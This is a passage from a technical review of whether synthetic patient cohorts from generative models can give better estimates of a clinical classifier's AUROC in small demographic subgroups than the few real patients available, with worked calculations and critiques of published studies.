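| Generator | TSTR gap in AUROC | TRTS gap in AUROC | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGen | 0.06–0.10 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.28–0.43 |
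| TimeAutoDiff | 0.006–0.011 | 0.017–0.039 | 0.08–0.15 |
| TimeDiff | 0.003–0.009 | 0.003–0.023 | 0.003–0.057 |
| Enhanced TimeAutoDiff | about 0.01 | 0.003–0.014 | 0.04–0.08 |

For deaths in eICU, TimeDiff's TRTS gap was 0.019, about six times its TSTR gap of 0.003. TimeDiff's synthetic patients were the hardest to tell from real ones, but the enhanced generator had smaller TRTS gaps overall. So neither the realism of synthetic patients nor their usefulness as training data reliably predicts how useful a generator will be in an audit.

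The range of 0.003 to 0.014 probably makes the enhanced generator look more accurate than it is. The range comes from the best weights for each dataset and task, and the comparison patients are the ones the generator trained on, so a generator that copied them would have a gap of zero. It also covers the whole population, where most pairs consist of patients from different cells, so the overall gap can be small even when errors inside individual cells are large.

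### Checks before using the cohort

The auditor first checks whether the synthetic patients have the requested attributes. A separate classifier, trained on real patients, predicts each synthetic patient's age, sex and race. For most CompDiff experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues accepted only versions with at least 98% accuracy for sex, 92% for race and a typical age error of no more than 10 years. Even a 10-year error is large for an audit with 20-year age bands, because many patients requested as 82-year-olds could look 74.

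The CT generator falls well short of those thresholds. Ibrahim and colleagues report a classification accuracy of about 85% for sex and 33% to 37% for age, where guessing among the five age groups would give 20%. Yet a classifier separated the synthetic covid-19 scans from the normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. A cohort requested as women over 80 may therefore have the right disease but the wrong age, so an audit could miss a failure specific to older women. An auditor should run the same classifier on real scans, because age may be hard to read from any CT image.

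This check is nearly useless for records with only four vital signs, because no classifier can reliably infer race from them. The best substitute is to compare the synthetic and real distributions within each group. For images, passing the check for race is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the CompDiff study, a classifier may recognise race partly from traces of the scanner or hospital site, and a generator can reproduce those traces.

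Outcome fidelity is harder to establish. Synthetic patients who die must differ from synthetic survivors in the same way, and by the same amount, as real patients do. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) tested four kinds of generator on 50,000 simulated adults, 4% of whom developed cardiovascular disease within five years. All four reproduced the overall distribution of each variable. But the diffusion generator and one other made blood pressure and body mass index less variable than they should be, the same fault as in the example above. The diffusion generator also inflated several hazard ratios, which measure how strongly a risk factor raises the event rate. A clinical model that relies on those factors would seem to perform better on this generator's patients than it does on real ones.

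Kuo and colleagues also trained risk models on the synthetic data and measured how far each model's calibration slope was from the ideal value of 1. For the best generator, the distance was 0.05 in the whole population, slightly smaller than for a model trained on the original data. Within five groups defined by social disadvantage, the distance was 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 when training on the original data.

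A single similarity score for the whole dataset can't replace a check within each group. Van Breugel and colleagues select the generator with the lowest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between real and synthetic data. On census data, where the model being tested was an income classifier rather than a clinical model, CTGAN had an MMD of 0.0014 and another generator 0.0034. Despite this seemingly small difference, their estimates of the classifier's accuracy in the largest racial group were off by 0.3 and 16 percentage points, respectively. In the second-largest group, CTGAN's estimate was off by 18 points, even though CTGAN had the best MMD.

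The most direct test of a synthetic cohort is to run the clinical model on synthetic and held-out real patients and compare the two sets of scores, separately for patients who died and those who survived, in every group large enough to give a clear result. The small group being audited has only 17 real deaths, so the comparison there can detect only large errors.

The last check is whether the generator has copied real patients. A generator that has memorised the cell's 17 deaths can produce 1,000 slight variations on them. The AUROC will then be about as wrong as the original estimate but appear far more precise. Copying also exposes patients' records, and this risk is greatest in rare groups, where a few attributes can identify a person.

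A common test measures the distance between synthetic records and the nearest real ones. This distance is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a good generator's patients should resemble real people. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) compares the distance from training records to their nearest synthetic record with the same distance for held-out records. If the closest 5% of training records lie within 0.8 of a synthetic record, and the closest 5% of held-out records lie within 1.0, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 suggests the generator stayed too close to its training data.

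Passing such a test doesn't prove a cohort is safe. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an exact match may be a coincidence and that finding none doesn't establish privacy. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that distance tests consistently missed leaks, including values that identified a single person, because the many other variables in a record hid the one that matched. It recommends membership inference attacks, in which a tester tries to work out who was in the training data. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) points out that the stronger attacks can require training many additional generators.

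Neither of the two designs above has been proven not to copy its training data. At least 76% of CompDiff's images passed a nearest-neighbour test, but Ibrahim and colleagues say this result doesn't prove that the generator memorised nothing. The Enhanced TimeAutoDiff paper calls its approach privacy-preserving, but it includes no formal privacy analysis and names one as an immediate priority. A hospital shouldn't share either kind of cohort on the assumption that artificial patients are anonymous.

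Checking for copying within the cell also requires real patients from the cell whom the generator hasn't used. Setting aside half of the 17 deaths would leave the generator with eight or nine to learn from.

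## What experiments with synthetic cohorts found

In four experiments, researchers tested whether a synthetic cohort or a small real test set gave the better estimate of a model's performance in narrow groups. All four followed much the same plan. The researchers measured performance on a large set of real patients and used the result as the reference value. They then estimated performance from fewer real patients and from a synthetic cohort, and recorded how far each estimate was from the reference.

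How much such a comparison proves depends on which real data trained the generator:

| Experiment | Generator's training data | Small real test set | Reference set | Share of the reference set that trained the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing, income data | 2,100 people | The same 2,100 | 19,600 people | None |
| Intensive care, eICU | About 51,000 patients | A fifth of them | The other four fifths | All |
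| Chest CT | 644 patients | 187 patients | 746 patients | About 70% |
| CompDiff, chest X-rays | 31,694 images | 6–47 images in each of the rarest cells | 28,174 images | None |

Only 3S Testing trained its generator on no more real data than the comparison test set contained. The other three experiments trained their generators on several times as many real patients or images as their small test sets contained.

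The reference value has a sampling error of its own. If two independent samples have standard errors a and b, their estimates differ on average by about

0.8 × √(a² + b²)

even if neither is biased. This makes it possible to check whether a reported error is plausible.

### Income and hospital records

Van Breugel and colleagues evaluated 3S Testing on five tabular datasets, including records of 6,882 covid-19 patients in Brazil. They give the most detail for census data on income, where they trained the classifier on 8,400 people, tested it on 2,100 and used another 19,600 to calculate the reference value. They repeated the experiment ten times, with a new test set each time.

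For intersections of two attributes, the average error in accuracy (not AUROC) was 11.90 with synthetic data and 20.29 with the real test set. Van Breugel and colleagues state no unit for these figures, but they report 0.13 and 0.21 for the income data alone, so the figures are evidently percentage points.

An error of 20 points is implausibly large for this real test set. The test set and the reference set come from the same population, so their accuracy estimates should differ only by sampling noise. The analysis left out intersections with fewer than 100 people. With 100 people, an accuracy estimate has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the average error should be about 4 points, and less in larger groups. Even if the minimum of 100 applied to the much larger reference set instead, noise in a group with 11 people in the test set would average at most about 13 points.

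Something other than noise must therefore contribute to the 20 points, perhaps the way the calculation handles missing groups. If the real test set's error is actually 4 points or less, it is smaller than the synthetic data's error of 12 points.

The results for single attributes are easier to interpret. The table shows the synthetic errors for five racial groups in the income data, next to the error that noise alone would produce in a real test set if the classifier were 85% accurate in every group:

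| Share of all people | People in the test set | Synthetic error, in points | Expected real error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,806 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 9% | 189 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 63 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 21 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 21 | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The synthetic data did well in the two smallest groups. The large error mentioned earlier was in the second-largest group, which already had enough real people for a usable estimate. The number of real records in a group evidently doesn't determine where a generator will be inaccurate.

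Van Breugel and colleagues report that, across the five datasets, synthetic data generally gave lower errors than the real test set in small groups, and lower errors than Miller and colleagues' evaluation model. The largest error over repeated test sets was also lower. These results support using the method to estimate accuracy on tabular data, but the intersectional figures shouldn't count as evidence until someone explains them.

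### Intensive care: lower errors in 32 cells

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to a clinical subgroup audit in their intensive-care study. They measured AUROC in patient groups defined jointly by age, sex and ethnicity, for a small neural network that predicted either death or a stay of more than three days. From each group in the generator's training data, they randomly drew a fifth of the patients as the small real test set and used the rest as the reference set. They repeated the draw five times.

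The synthetic cohort for each cell was as large as the reference set. These are the average errors in AUROC for Enhanced TimeAutoDiff:

| Database and outcome | Small real test set | Synthetic cohort | Reduction | Cells where the synthetic error was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 33% | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 36% | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 43% | 84% |
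| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 37% | 76% |

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 50 %", but none of the four averages fell by that much. In MIMIC-III, the enhanced generator's errors were close to those of the original TimeAutoDiff, which were 0.081 for deaths and 0.043 for long stays. The enhanced generator's extra training losses therefore helped mainly in eICU.

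The average error of 0.075 reported for the real test set looks reasonable. In eICU, an average cell of the small test set would hold about 320 patients and 18 deaths, close to the running example of 300 and 17. At an AUROC of 0.80, noise would make the AUROCs of the two real samples differ by about 0.06 on average. Real cells vary in size, and the small ones would push that average up towards 0.075.

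The percentages in the last column are harder to explain. For eICU deaths, the original TimeAutoDiff had the lower error in 48% of cells, which can't be a count out of 32, because 15 cells would be 47% and 16 would be 50%. All twelve percentages that Ibrahim and colleagues report for their three generators are multiples of 4, which fits counts out of 25.

Seven cells may have dropped out because they were too small to compute an AUROC, but it would be odd for the same number to drop out in both databases and for both outcomes. The experiment also had 25 runs per condition (five classifiers on each of five synthetic datasets), so the percentages might somehow count runs instead of cells. Which explanation is right matters because any missing cells are probably the smallest ones, where an auditor most needs help.

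A synthetic cohort can also lower the average error without being better in most cells. For eICU deaths, the original TimeAutoDiff reduced the average error from 0.075 to 0.061, but it did better than the real test set in fewer than half the cells. Large gains in those cells must have outweighed losses in the others.

### Testing on all the real patients instead

The generator was trained on the patients used to compute the reference value, so its error would probably be larger for new patients. The comparison also limited only the real-data method to a small test set. None of these patients had been used to train the classifier, so an auditor with the generator's training data could test the classifier on all of it.

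The published errors can be used to estimate the error from testing on the full set. If the whole cell gives a standard error of s, a fifth of the patients gives √5 × s and the other four fifths give √1.25 × s. The difference between those two estimates therefore has a standard error of √6.25 × s, or 2.5s. Dividing the reported error of the small test set by 2.5 gives the average error from testing on everyone.

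To compare the synthetic cohort fairly, one must also remove the reference set's noise from its reported error. On average that noise is √1.25/2.5, or 45%, of the small test set's error. Subtracting its square from the square of the synthetic error, and taking the root, gives the third column below:

| Database and outcome | Synthetic error, as reported | Synthetic error, without the reference's noise | Error from testing on all real patients |
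|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| eICU, long stay | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

These figures are rough because they use averages over cells of very different sizes, but they suggest that testing on all the real patients would have been slightly more accurate in three of the four comparisons. The subtraction also assumes that the synthetic cohort is independent of the reference patients. If the generator reproduced some of the noise in those patients' data, its true error is larger than the third column shows.

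The experiment does support a different use, which Ibrahim and colleagues mention as a motive. A hospital that can't release its records could train a generator on them and give the synthetic cohort to an outside auditor who has only a few patients. The auditor would then benefit from records that never leave the hospital. But if the hospital can run the model itself, it could send the auditor the AUROC, or the counts of events and non-events at each score.

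To reproduce the auditor's situation, researchers would have to train the generator on data from other cells plus only the small sample from the cell under audit. They could then use the remaining patients in that cell to calculate an independent reference value.

### Chest CT: 1,500 slices from about 17 patients

In their CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues audited a classifier that looks for covid-19 in single slices of a scan, in ten cells of sex and age. They measured errors in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares yes-or-no predictions with the truth:

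MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC of about 0.

Unlike AUROC, MCC depends on the decision threshold and on how common the disease is. With 500 infected and 500 normal slices, a classifier that labels 99% of each group correctly has an MCC of 0.98. With 10 infected and 990 normal slices, a classifier that makes 10 false alarms and misses no infections is also right 99% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.70. This may be one reason a classifier with an MCC of 0.98 on the whole real test set averaged only 0.78 over the ten cells.

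Ibrahim and colleagues divided the cells by the number of slices in the small real test set. These are the average errors in MCC:

| Slices in the small real test set | Small real test set | Synthetic cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic cohort had less than half as much error as the real test set in the smaller patient groups, but about two and a half times as much in the larger ones.

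The small test set has 16,761 slices from 187 patients, or about 90 slices each. At that rate, a cell with 1,500 slices represents about 17 patients. The cells for women under 20 and women over 80 have fewer than 200 slices each, so they may contain only two or three patients.

Ibrahim and colleagues highlight women under 20, for whom the error in estimated F1 (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision) was 57 times smaller with synthetic patients than with real ones (0.002 against 0.114). With so few real patients, the estimate from them was unlikely to be reliable, and one close match by the synthetic cohort could easily be luck. The published confidence intervals don't show this uncertainty, because they cover variation between training runs of the classifier and between synthetic cohorts, but not between patients.

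The reference set overlaps with the generator's training data here too. Ibrahim and colleagues merged the generator's 62,829 training slices with 24,969 others, then divided the pool by patient into the reference set and the small test set. They chose the added slices to include more patients from rare groups, so the overlap is probably smaller in the rare cells and may have helped the synthetic cohort least there, although those are the cells where it did best.

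The classifier was not trained on any of the 933 patients in this pool. An auditor with the generator's training data could therefore have tested the classifier on all 644 patients in that data, more than three times the 187 in the small test set.

The synthetic cohort also ranked the cells more accurately than the small real test set did. It put seven of them in the same order as the reference set, by both MCC and sensitivity. The small real test set's rank correlation with the reference set was 0.61 for MCC and 0.68 for sensitivity. A random ordering of seven cells has a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

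The agreement on MCC may be partly because the synthetic cohort had the same mix of infected and normal slices in each cell as the reference set, and MCC depends on that mix. But this can't explain the whole result, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the mix. It is also unclear how the images could reproduce differences between age groups, when a separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of them. The overlap with the reference set may have helped, and repeating the experiment with new patients would show how much.

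Some of the error in the synthetic estimates comes from the threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier's overall MCC was 0.047 lower on synthetic slices than on real ones. With a threshold of 0.24, which Ibrahim and colleagues chose on separate real data, the difference was 0.026. The study provides little evidence about errors in AUROC, because the overall AUROC was above 0.998 on both real and synthetic slices.

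### Chest X-rays with an independent reference

Ibrahim and colleagues designed the CompDiff audit more carefully, using reference images that neither the generators nor the classifier had been trained on. They measured the classifier's average AUROC over 14 labels, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. In 27 of the 32 cells, every cohort gave an estimate. They ranked these 27 cells by size and divided them into three sets of nine.

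In the nine rarest cells, the average error was 0.023 for CompDiff and 0.074 for the small real test set, which had between 6 and 47 images in each cell. In the nine most abundant cells, the real test set had the lower average error, at 0.010 compared with 0.038 for CompDiff. In the nine cells between these, FairDiffusion had the lowest average error, at 0.016, compared with 0.028 for CompDiff.

CompDiff's error in the rarest cells is about as low as sampling noise allowed the experiment to measure. The 95% intervals there averaged 0.095 wide for the reference set and 0.110 for CompDiff, which correspond to standard errors of about 0.024 and 0.028. Two unbiased samples with those standard errors would differ by about 0.03 on average. There is therefore no sign of bias in these cells, although nine cells are too few to rule it out. In the abundant cells, where noise is much smaller, most of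 the 0.038 error is probably bias.

The small real test set's intervals for the rarest cells, however, were probably too narrow. They were 0.167 wide on average, which by the same calculation implies an average error of about 0.04, but the actual error was 0.074, nearly twice that.

Asian women aged 60 to 80 are the clearest example. The classifier's AUROC for this group was 0.878 on 51 real test images, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.93. The reference value from 211 images was 0.783, well below that interval. An auditor with only the 51 images would have concluded, with some confidence, that the classifier worked much better for these women than it did. CompDiff's estimate was closer to the reference, at 0.777, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.82.

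The two real estimates differ by about three standard errors, which sampling noise alone would rarely produce. Repeated images of the same patient may have made the interval too narrow. In the study's standard test set, the 298 images of Asian patients come from 155 people. The estimates may also average over different labels. A cell of six images can hardly contain both a positive and a negative example of each of the 14 labels, so its average probably covers fewer labels than the reference does.

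This case makes CompDiff look a little better than it usually is. The group has 51 test images, too many to be one of the nine rarest cells, and CompDiff's error of 0.006 is well below its average of 0.028 in the middle nine.

A second audit, on a synthetic copy of the whole standard test set, shows that a generator can reproduce one measure closely and still get another wrong. On CompDiff's images, the classifier's overall AUROC for eight labels was within 0.010 of its value on real images. The underdiagnosis rate, the share of diseased images that the classifier labels as having no finding, was off by 0.097 with CompDiff and by 0.235 and 0.284 with the other two generators. As in the CT study, a measure that depends on a threshold was less reliable than AUROC. Even for AUROC, CompDiff's largest error in a single sex, race or age group was 0.075, which is larger than many of the gaps an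 audit would look for.

The main weakness is that each of these audits used one classifier, trained once. A classifier that relied on different image features might expose different faults in the generator, which can't be seen in the averages over nine cells. Ibrahim and colleagues say the audits need to be repeated with other trained classifiers.

### Would a simpler estimate have done as well?

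In the rarest patient groups in the X-ray data, synthetic images from every generator gave a lower estimation error than the small real test set. Even RoentGen-v2, whose images the two radiologists found much less realistic, had an error of 0.037, half that of the real images. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from replacing a very noisy estimate with a stable one, whatever its source.

The simplest stable estimate uses no generator and gives every cell the average AUROC of all the cells. If the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.03 across cells, this estimate has an average error of about 0.024, practically the same as CompDiff's 0.023. The shrinkage methods described earlier should do at least as well.

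None of the three studies by Ibrahim and colleagues compares the synthetic cohorts with an estimate of this kind, although the intensive-care paper cites Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether a generator adds anything to simpler ways of borrowing information.

A synthetic cohort might identify a failing cell, which a common average can never do. Researchers could test this by training a classifier with a known fault in one cell and counting how often the synthetic cohort reveals it. None of the four experiments included such a test. The CT study came closest, because its classifier performed very unevenly across the cells and the synthetic cohort ranked seven of them correctly.

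The intensive-care, CT and X-ray studies also share five authors, from Maastricht University and the Belgian research organisation VITO, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. Van Breugel and colleagues are a separate group but measured mainly accuracy, on tabular data, so their results don't confirm the findings for AUROC. The code for the intensive-care, CT and X-ray studies is public, and another team could start by repeating the intensive-care experiment while withholding the reference patients' data from the generator.

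## When synthetic patients help and how uncertain the result is

An auditor with 17 deaths in a cell can compute the AUROC on the real patients or on a synthetic cohort. The estimate from real patients has no systematic error but is very noisy. Using a synthetic cohort leaves little noise, but the estimate may have a systematic error that more synthetic patients can't fix. Which estimate is likely to be closer to the truth depends on how many real patients the cell has and how good the generator is.

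### Where the two errors cross

The real estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error is just its sampling variance:

real error² = standard error²

For the synthetic estimate, imagine first that the auditor generates unlimited patients. The AUROC then settles on a value that belongs to the trained generator, and this value can miss the truth for two reasons. A generator of this design may get the cell wrong on average, whichever real patients it learns from, which is its bias. The particular patients in the training data also push the value up or down, which adds variance. A finite cohort adds ordinary sampling noise on top:

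synthetic error² = bias² + training variance + sampling variance of the cohort

Generating more patients shrinks only the last term. If the bias is 0.024 and the training data add a standard deviation of 0.018, the first two terms sum to 0.0009. The square root of that sum, the generator error, is 0.03. A cohort of 1,000 deaths and 1,000 survivors has a standard error of about 0.010, which makes the total error 0.032. A million patients would reduce the total only to 0.030.

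The real sample becomes the better choice once its standard error falls below the generator error. In the running example, the cell of 300 patients and 17 deaths has a standard error of 0.0655, so a generator error of 0.03 wins easily. At the same death rate, the Hanley–McNeil standard error reaches 0.03 at about 1,400 patients, or 79 deaths. Beyond that, the real patients give the better estimate:

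| Generator error | Patients at the crossover | Deaths at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,200 | 181 |
| 0.03 | 1,400 | 79 |
| 0.05 | 510 | 29 |
| 0.08 | 200 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 130 | 7 |

Halving the generator error raises the crossover about fourfold, so a rough guess at that error gives a very rough crossover. The crossover also depends on the choice of formula. With Newcombe's version, the crossover for an error of 0.03 is at about 1,000 patients and 58 deaths.

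The errors in the experiments above are average absolute errors, which are about 0.8 times the root mean squared error used here, so a published figure needs converting before use. An average of 0.024, for example, corresponds to 0.03. The crossover also needs adjusting, because the table holds the generator error fixed as the cell grows. In practice the extra patients would also help train the generator, which would push the crossover somewhat higher.

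*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* has a simpler rule, which is to bootstrap the real estimate and skip synthetic data if the variance is below a small threshold such as 0.05. Taken literally, a variance of 0.05 is a standard error of 0.22, and the cell of 300 would pass with a variance of 0.004. Even if 0.05 is meant as a standard error, a fixed threshold leaves out the generator error, which should itself be the threshold.

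### Why the cell can't reveal the generator's error

With 17 deaths in the cell, comparing the synthetic AUROC with the real one gives almost no information about the generator error. If that error were 0.03, a test at the 5% level would detect it about 7% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

More real patients would solve the problem but also remove the need for the generator. Measuring an error of 0.03 requires a standard error well below 0.03, and a cell with enough patients for that is already past the crossover.

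The overall quality of the generator is a poor guide as well. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, expect generators to be least accurate where real records are scarce. Using covid-19 records, they trained prediction models on a single synthetic dataset and tested them on real patients. Overall, these models did about as well as one trained on real records, but they did worse in most of the underrepresented groups. This pattern isn't dependable enough to use as a correction, because in the income data described earlier, the largest synthetic error was in the second-largest racial group.

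### Why resampling synthetic patients gives a false interval

If an auditor treats the synthetic cohort as real and computes a DeLong or bootstrap interval from it, the interval measures only how much the AUROC would vary between cohorts from the same trained generator. It includes the third term of the error but omits the first two.

Suppose the generator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, half the cohort died, and the true AUROC is 0.80. These are the ordinary 95% intervals and how often they would include the true value:

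| Synthetic patients | Width of the interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.12 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 0.039 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 0.012 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2% |

The auditor can make the interval as narrow as they like by generating more synthetic patients, but the narrower it gets, the less often it contains the true value. With a million patients, the interval will almost certainly miss the true value, even though the estimate is as good as this generator can make it.

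Published audits use intervals of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues computed theirs for the chest X-rays of Asian women aged 60 to 80 from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Resampling images doesn't measure how the result would have changed if the generator had been trained on other patients, or how much its images of these women differ from real ones.

### Ensembles of generators

3S Testing tries to measure the missing uncertainty by training several generators instead of one. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar call the technique a deep generative ensemble. The auditor trains K generators on the same real data, each from a different random starting point, makes a synthetic cohort with each, and computes the clinical model's performance on every cohort. With Aₖ for the result from generator k,

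mean = (1/K) × Σ Aₖ  and  variance = Σ (Aₖ − mean)² / (K − 1)

The interval runs from two standard deviations below the mean to two above it. If five generators give AUROCs of 0.77, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83, the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.022 and the interval is 0.76 to 0.84. Generating more patients from each generator doesn't shrink the interval to zero, because the AUROCs still differ between generators.

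*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* tests these intervals over 20 random splits of each of its five datasets. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than both bootstrap intervals from the real test set and intervals from Miller and colleagues' evaluation model, and they included the reference value more often. This is encouraging, but the comparison averages over datasets, so it can't show whether coverage holds up in one difficult group. The bootstrap is also a weak baseline in tiny groups, where its interval can shrink to a single point.

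For subgroups cut to fewer than ten people, the ensemble intervals were 0.1 to 0.2 wide, and the paper recommends collecting more data in that case. Even these intervals may be too narrow. With ten real records and an accuracy of 85%, an ordinary interval is about 0.44 wide, at least twice the width of the ensemble's. The narrower intervals are justified only if what the generators learned from other groups is also true of this one.

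The ensemble can't check this, because it measures only disagreement. If every generator makes the same mistake, they agree and the interval is narrow. Suppose each generator's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and the two together always have a standard deviation of 0.03. With five generators, coverage would be:

| Shared error | Each generator's own error | Coverage of the ensemble interval |
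|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 99% |
| 0.021 | 0.021 | 86% |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 48% |

Training more generators hardly helps in the last row. With an unlimited number, coverage would rise only to about 52%.

The generators probably share a large part of their error. They all have the same design, so they share whatever that design gets wrong. They also learn from the same 17 deaths. If those patients happen to be unusually easy to rank, every generator will learn that patients who die in this cell are easy to rank. A different random start doesn't change which patients the hospital treated, so the ensemble misses much of the training variance as well as the bias.

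In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, for example, a prediction model for covid-19 patients scored 0.912 on held-out real data, but ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 generators estimated its performance at 0.819, 0.810 and 0.815. The error stayed at about 0.10 as the ensemble grew from 5 to 20 generators. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute such underestimates to blurred labels in the synthetic data, and they suggest further research on errors common to all the generators.

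One improvement is to train each generator on a different bootstrap resample of the real patients, so that the disagreement between generators also reflects which patients were in the data. This disagreement would still not reveal a fault in the design, because every resample would reproduce it.

### Combining rules for several synthetic datasets

Statisticians met this problem long before deep generators. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed releasing synthetic records in place of confidential ones, and Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, worked out how to compute valid intervals from them. The data holder releases M synthetic datasets. The analyst computes the estimate and its ordinary variance in each, then combines them:

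total variance = (1 + 1/M) × b − v

Here b is the variance of the M estimates around their mean, and v is the average of their ordinary variances.

*Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2014) gives a clear derivation of why v is subtracted rather than added. Each synthetic dataset comes from a model with newly drawn parameters, and the spread of those draws reflects how uncertain the parameters are given the real data. The M estimates therefore vary because of both uncertainty about the real population and sampling noise within each synthetic dataset. Subtracting v removes the sampling noise and leaves the uncertainty about the population, which is what the analyst wants to know.

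If five synthetic cohorts of 2,000 patients give AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.86, then b is 0.00435 and v is about 0.0001. The total variance is therefore 0.0051 and the standard error is 0.072, slightly larger than the 0.0655 from the 17 real deaths.

*Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that the total variance can come out negative, which requires an adjusted formula. With five cohorts of only 300 patients and 17 deaths each, this would happen about 20% of the time. An auditor can avoid it by generating large cohorts, which make v negligible.

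Raab and colleagues also derived a rule for a single synthetic dataset. With n real records and k synthetic ones, the analyst multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + k/n)

In the running example, a synthetic cohort of 300,000 patients with 17,000 deaths has an ordinary standard error of 0.0021. The correction factor is √1,001, or 31.6, which brings the standard error to 0.0655 again, so the thousandfold increase in patients has not reduced it. In this correction, n must be the number of real patients in the cell. An auditor who enters the 51,000 patients in the generator's whole training set would get a standard error of 0.005, as if all of them were Black women over 70.

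Both rules require the synthesis model to be correct, meaning that real patients arise from a model of that form. Raab and colleagues consider this highly unlikely to hold exactly, so they regard all inference from synthetic data as approximate. If it did hold for a model that borrows between groups, the first rule could legitimately give a narrower interval than the cell's own patients allow. But the model would then have to be right about how groups resemble one another, which is the assumption in doubt.

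### What goes wrong with deep generators

Deep generators don't meet the conditions of these rules because it is hard to draw a neural network's parameters from the range that the data support. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that random restarts only crudely approximate such draws. A team centred on Ghent University has measured how much this matters.

Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, treated 45,222 people in census data as a whole population. They drew samples of 5,000, trained a generator on each, and made 5,000 synthetic people from it. They then checked how often 95% intervals from the synthetic people included the population value, with and without the correction, which here is √2. One generator was Synthpop, which builds records from a series of simpler statistical models. The other was CTGAN, the type used in 3S Testing:

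| Generator | Quantity | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | Mean age | 84% | 95% |
| Synthpop | Effect of age on income | 71% | 87% |
| CTGAN | Mean age | 12% | 13% |
| CTGAN | Effect of age on income | 59% | 77% |

The CTGAN estimates of mean age were nearly right on average, but they varied about 16 times as much from one trained generator to the next as their standard errors implied. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.41 still leaves them far too small.

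More training data doesn't fix the interval either. An ordinary standard error halves when the sample quadruples. But when Decruyenaere and colleagues used CTGAN's records to estimate the share of patients on a therapy, in a simulation with five clinical variables, quadrupling the sample cut the estimate's variation by only about a quarter. The gap between the reported and actual error therefore widened as the samples grew.

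Another result from the simulation is more relevant to AUROC. Age had almost no effect on death in CTGAN's records. The estimated effect was 96% too small with 50 training patients and 98% with 5,000. A mortality model that relies on age would look almost useless on such a cohort, and an auditor might not notice the problem with the usual checks, because the measure the team used to tune CTGAN compares variables one at a time. The study did not cover AUROC or diffusion models, though Decruyenaere and colleagues expect diffusion models to have the same problem.

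In their next study, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues address this problem by shifting the synthetic records until they agree with the real sample on the quantity of interest. This is simple for an average. If a very large synthetic cohort has a mean age of 71 and the real patients have a mean age of 74, the method adds three years to every synthetic patient's age. A regression coefficient needs a more complicated shift based on the same idea.

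They tested this by treating the 19,285 complete cases in a stroke trial as the population and drawing samples of 500. The true difference in the risk of death between patients given aspirin and the rest was −0.009. In the 15 repetitions they display, the ordinary synthetic interval excluded that value 7 times, while the interval from shifted records always included it. Coverage also improved in their simulations, but it stayed below 95% for the regression coefficient from CTGAN.

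After the shift, the variance of the estimate with m synthetic and n real records is approximately

(1/m + 1/n) × variance of a single record's contribution

As m grows, the first part vanishes, leaving only the second, which is the variance of the real sample. Decruyenaere and colleagues confirmed this with a million synthetic census records. The intervals were about as long as those from the original data, whether the generator was trained on 50 people or 45,222. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. In a simulated logistic regression with 200 real and 200 synthetic records, one coefficient had a standard error of 1.41 when estimated naively from the synthetic records. With the paper's method it was 0.87, the same as in the real data.

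That is a good outcome for these methods, which are meant to let outsiders analyse records they aren't allowed to see. But the auditor of a small cell already has the real records and wants a more accurate estimate than those records alone can give.

### Correcting the cohort with the real patients

A tempting repair borrows the logic of prediction-powered inference. Measure the generator's error on the real patients in the cell, then subtract it from the synthetic estimate:

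corrected AUROC = synthetic AUROC + (real AUROC − synthetic AUROC)
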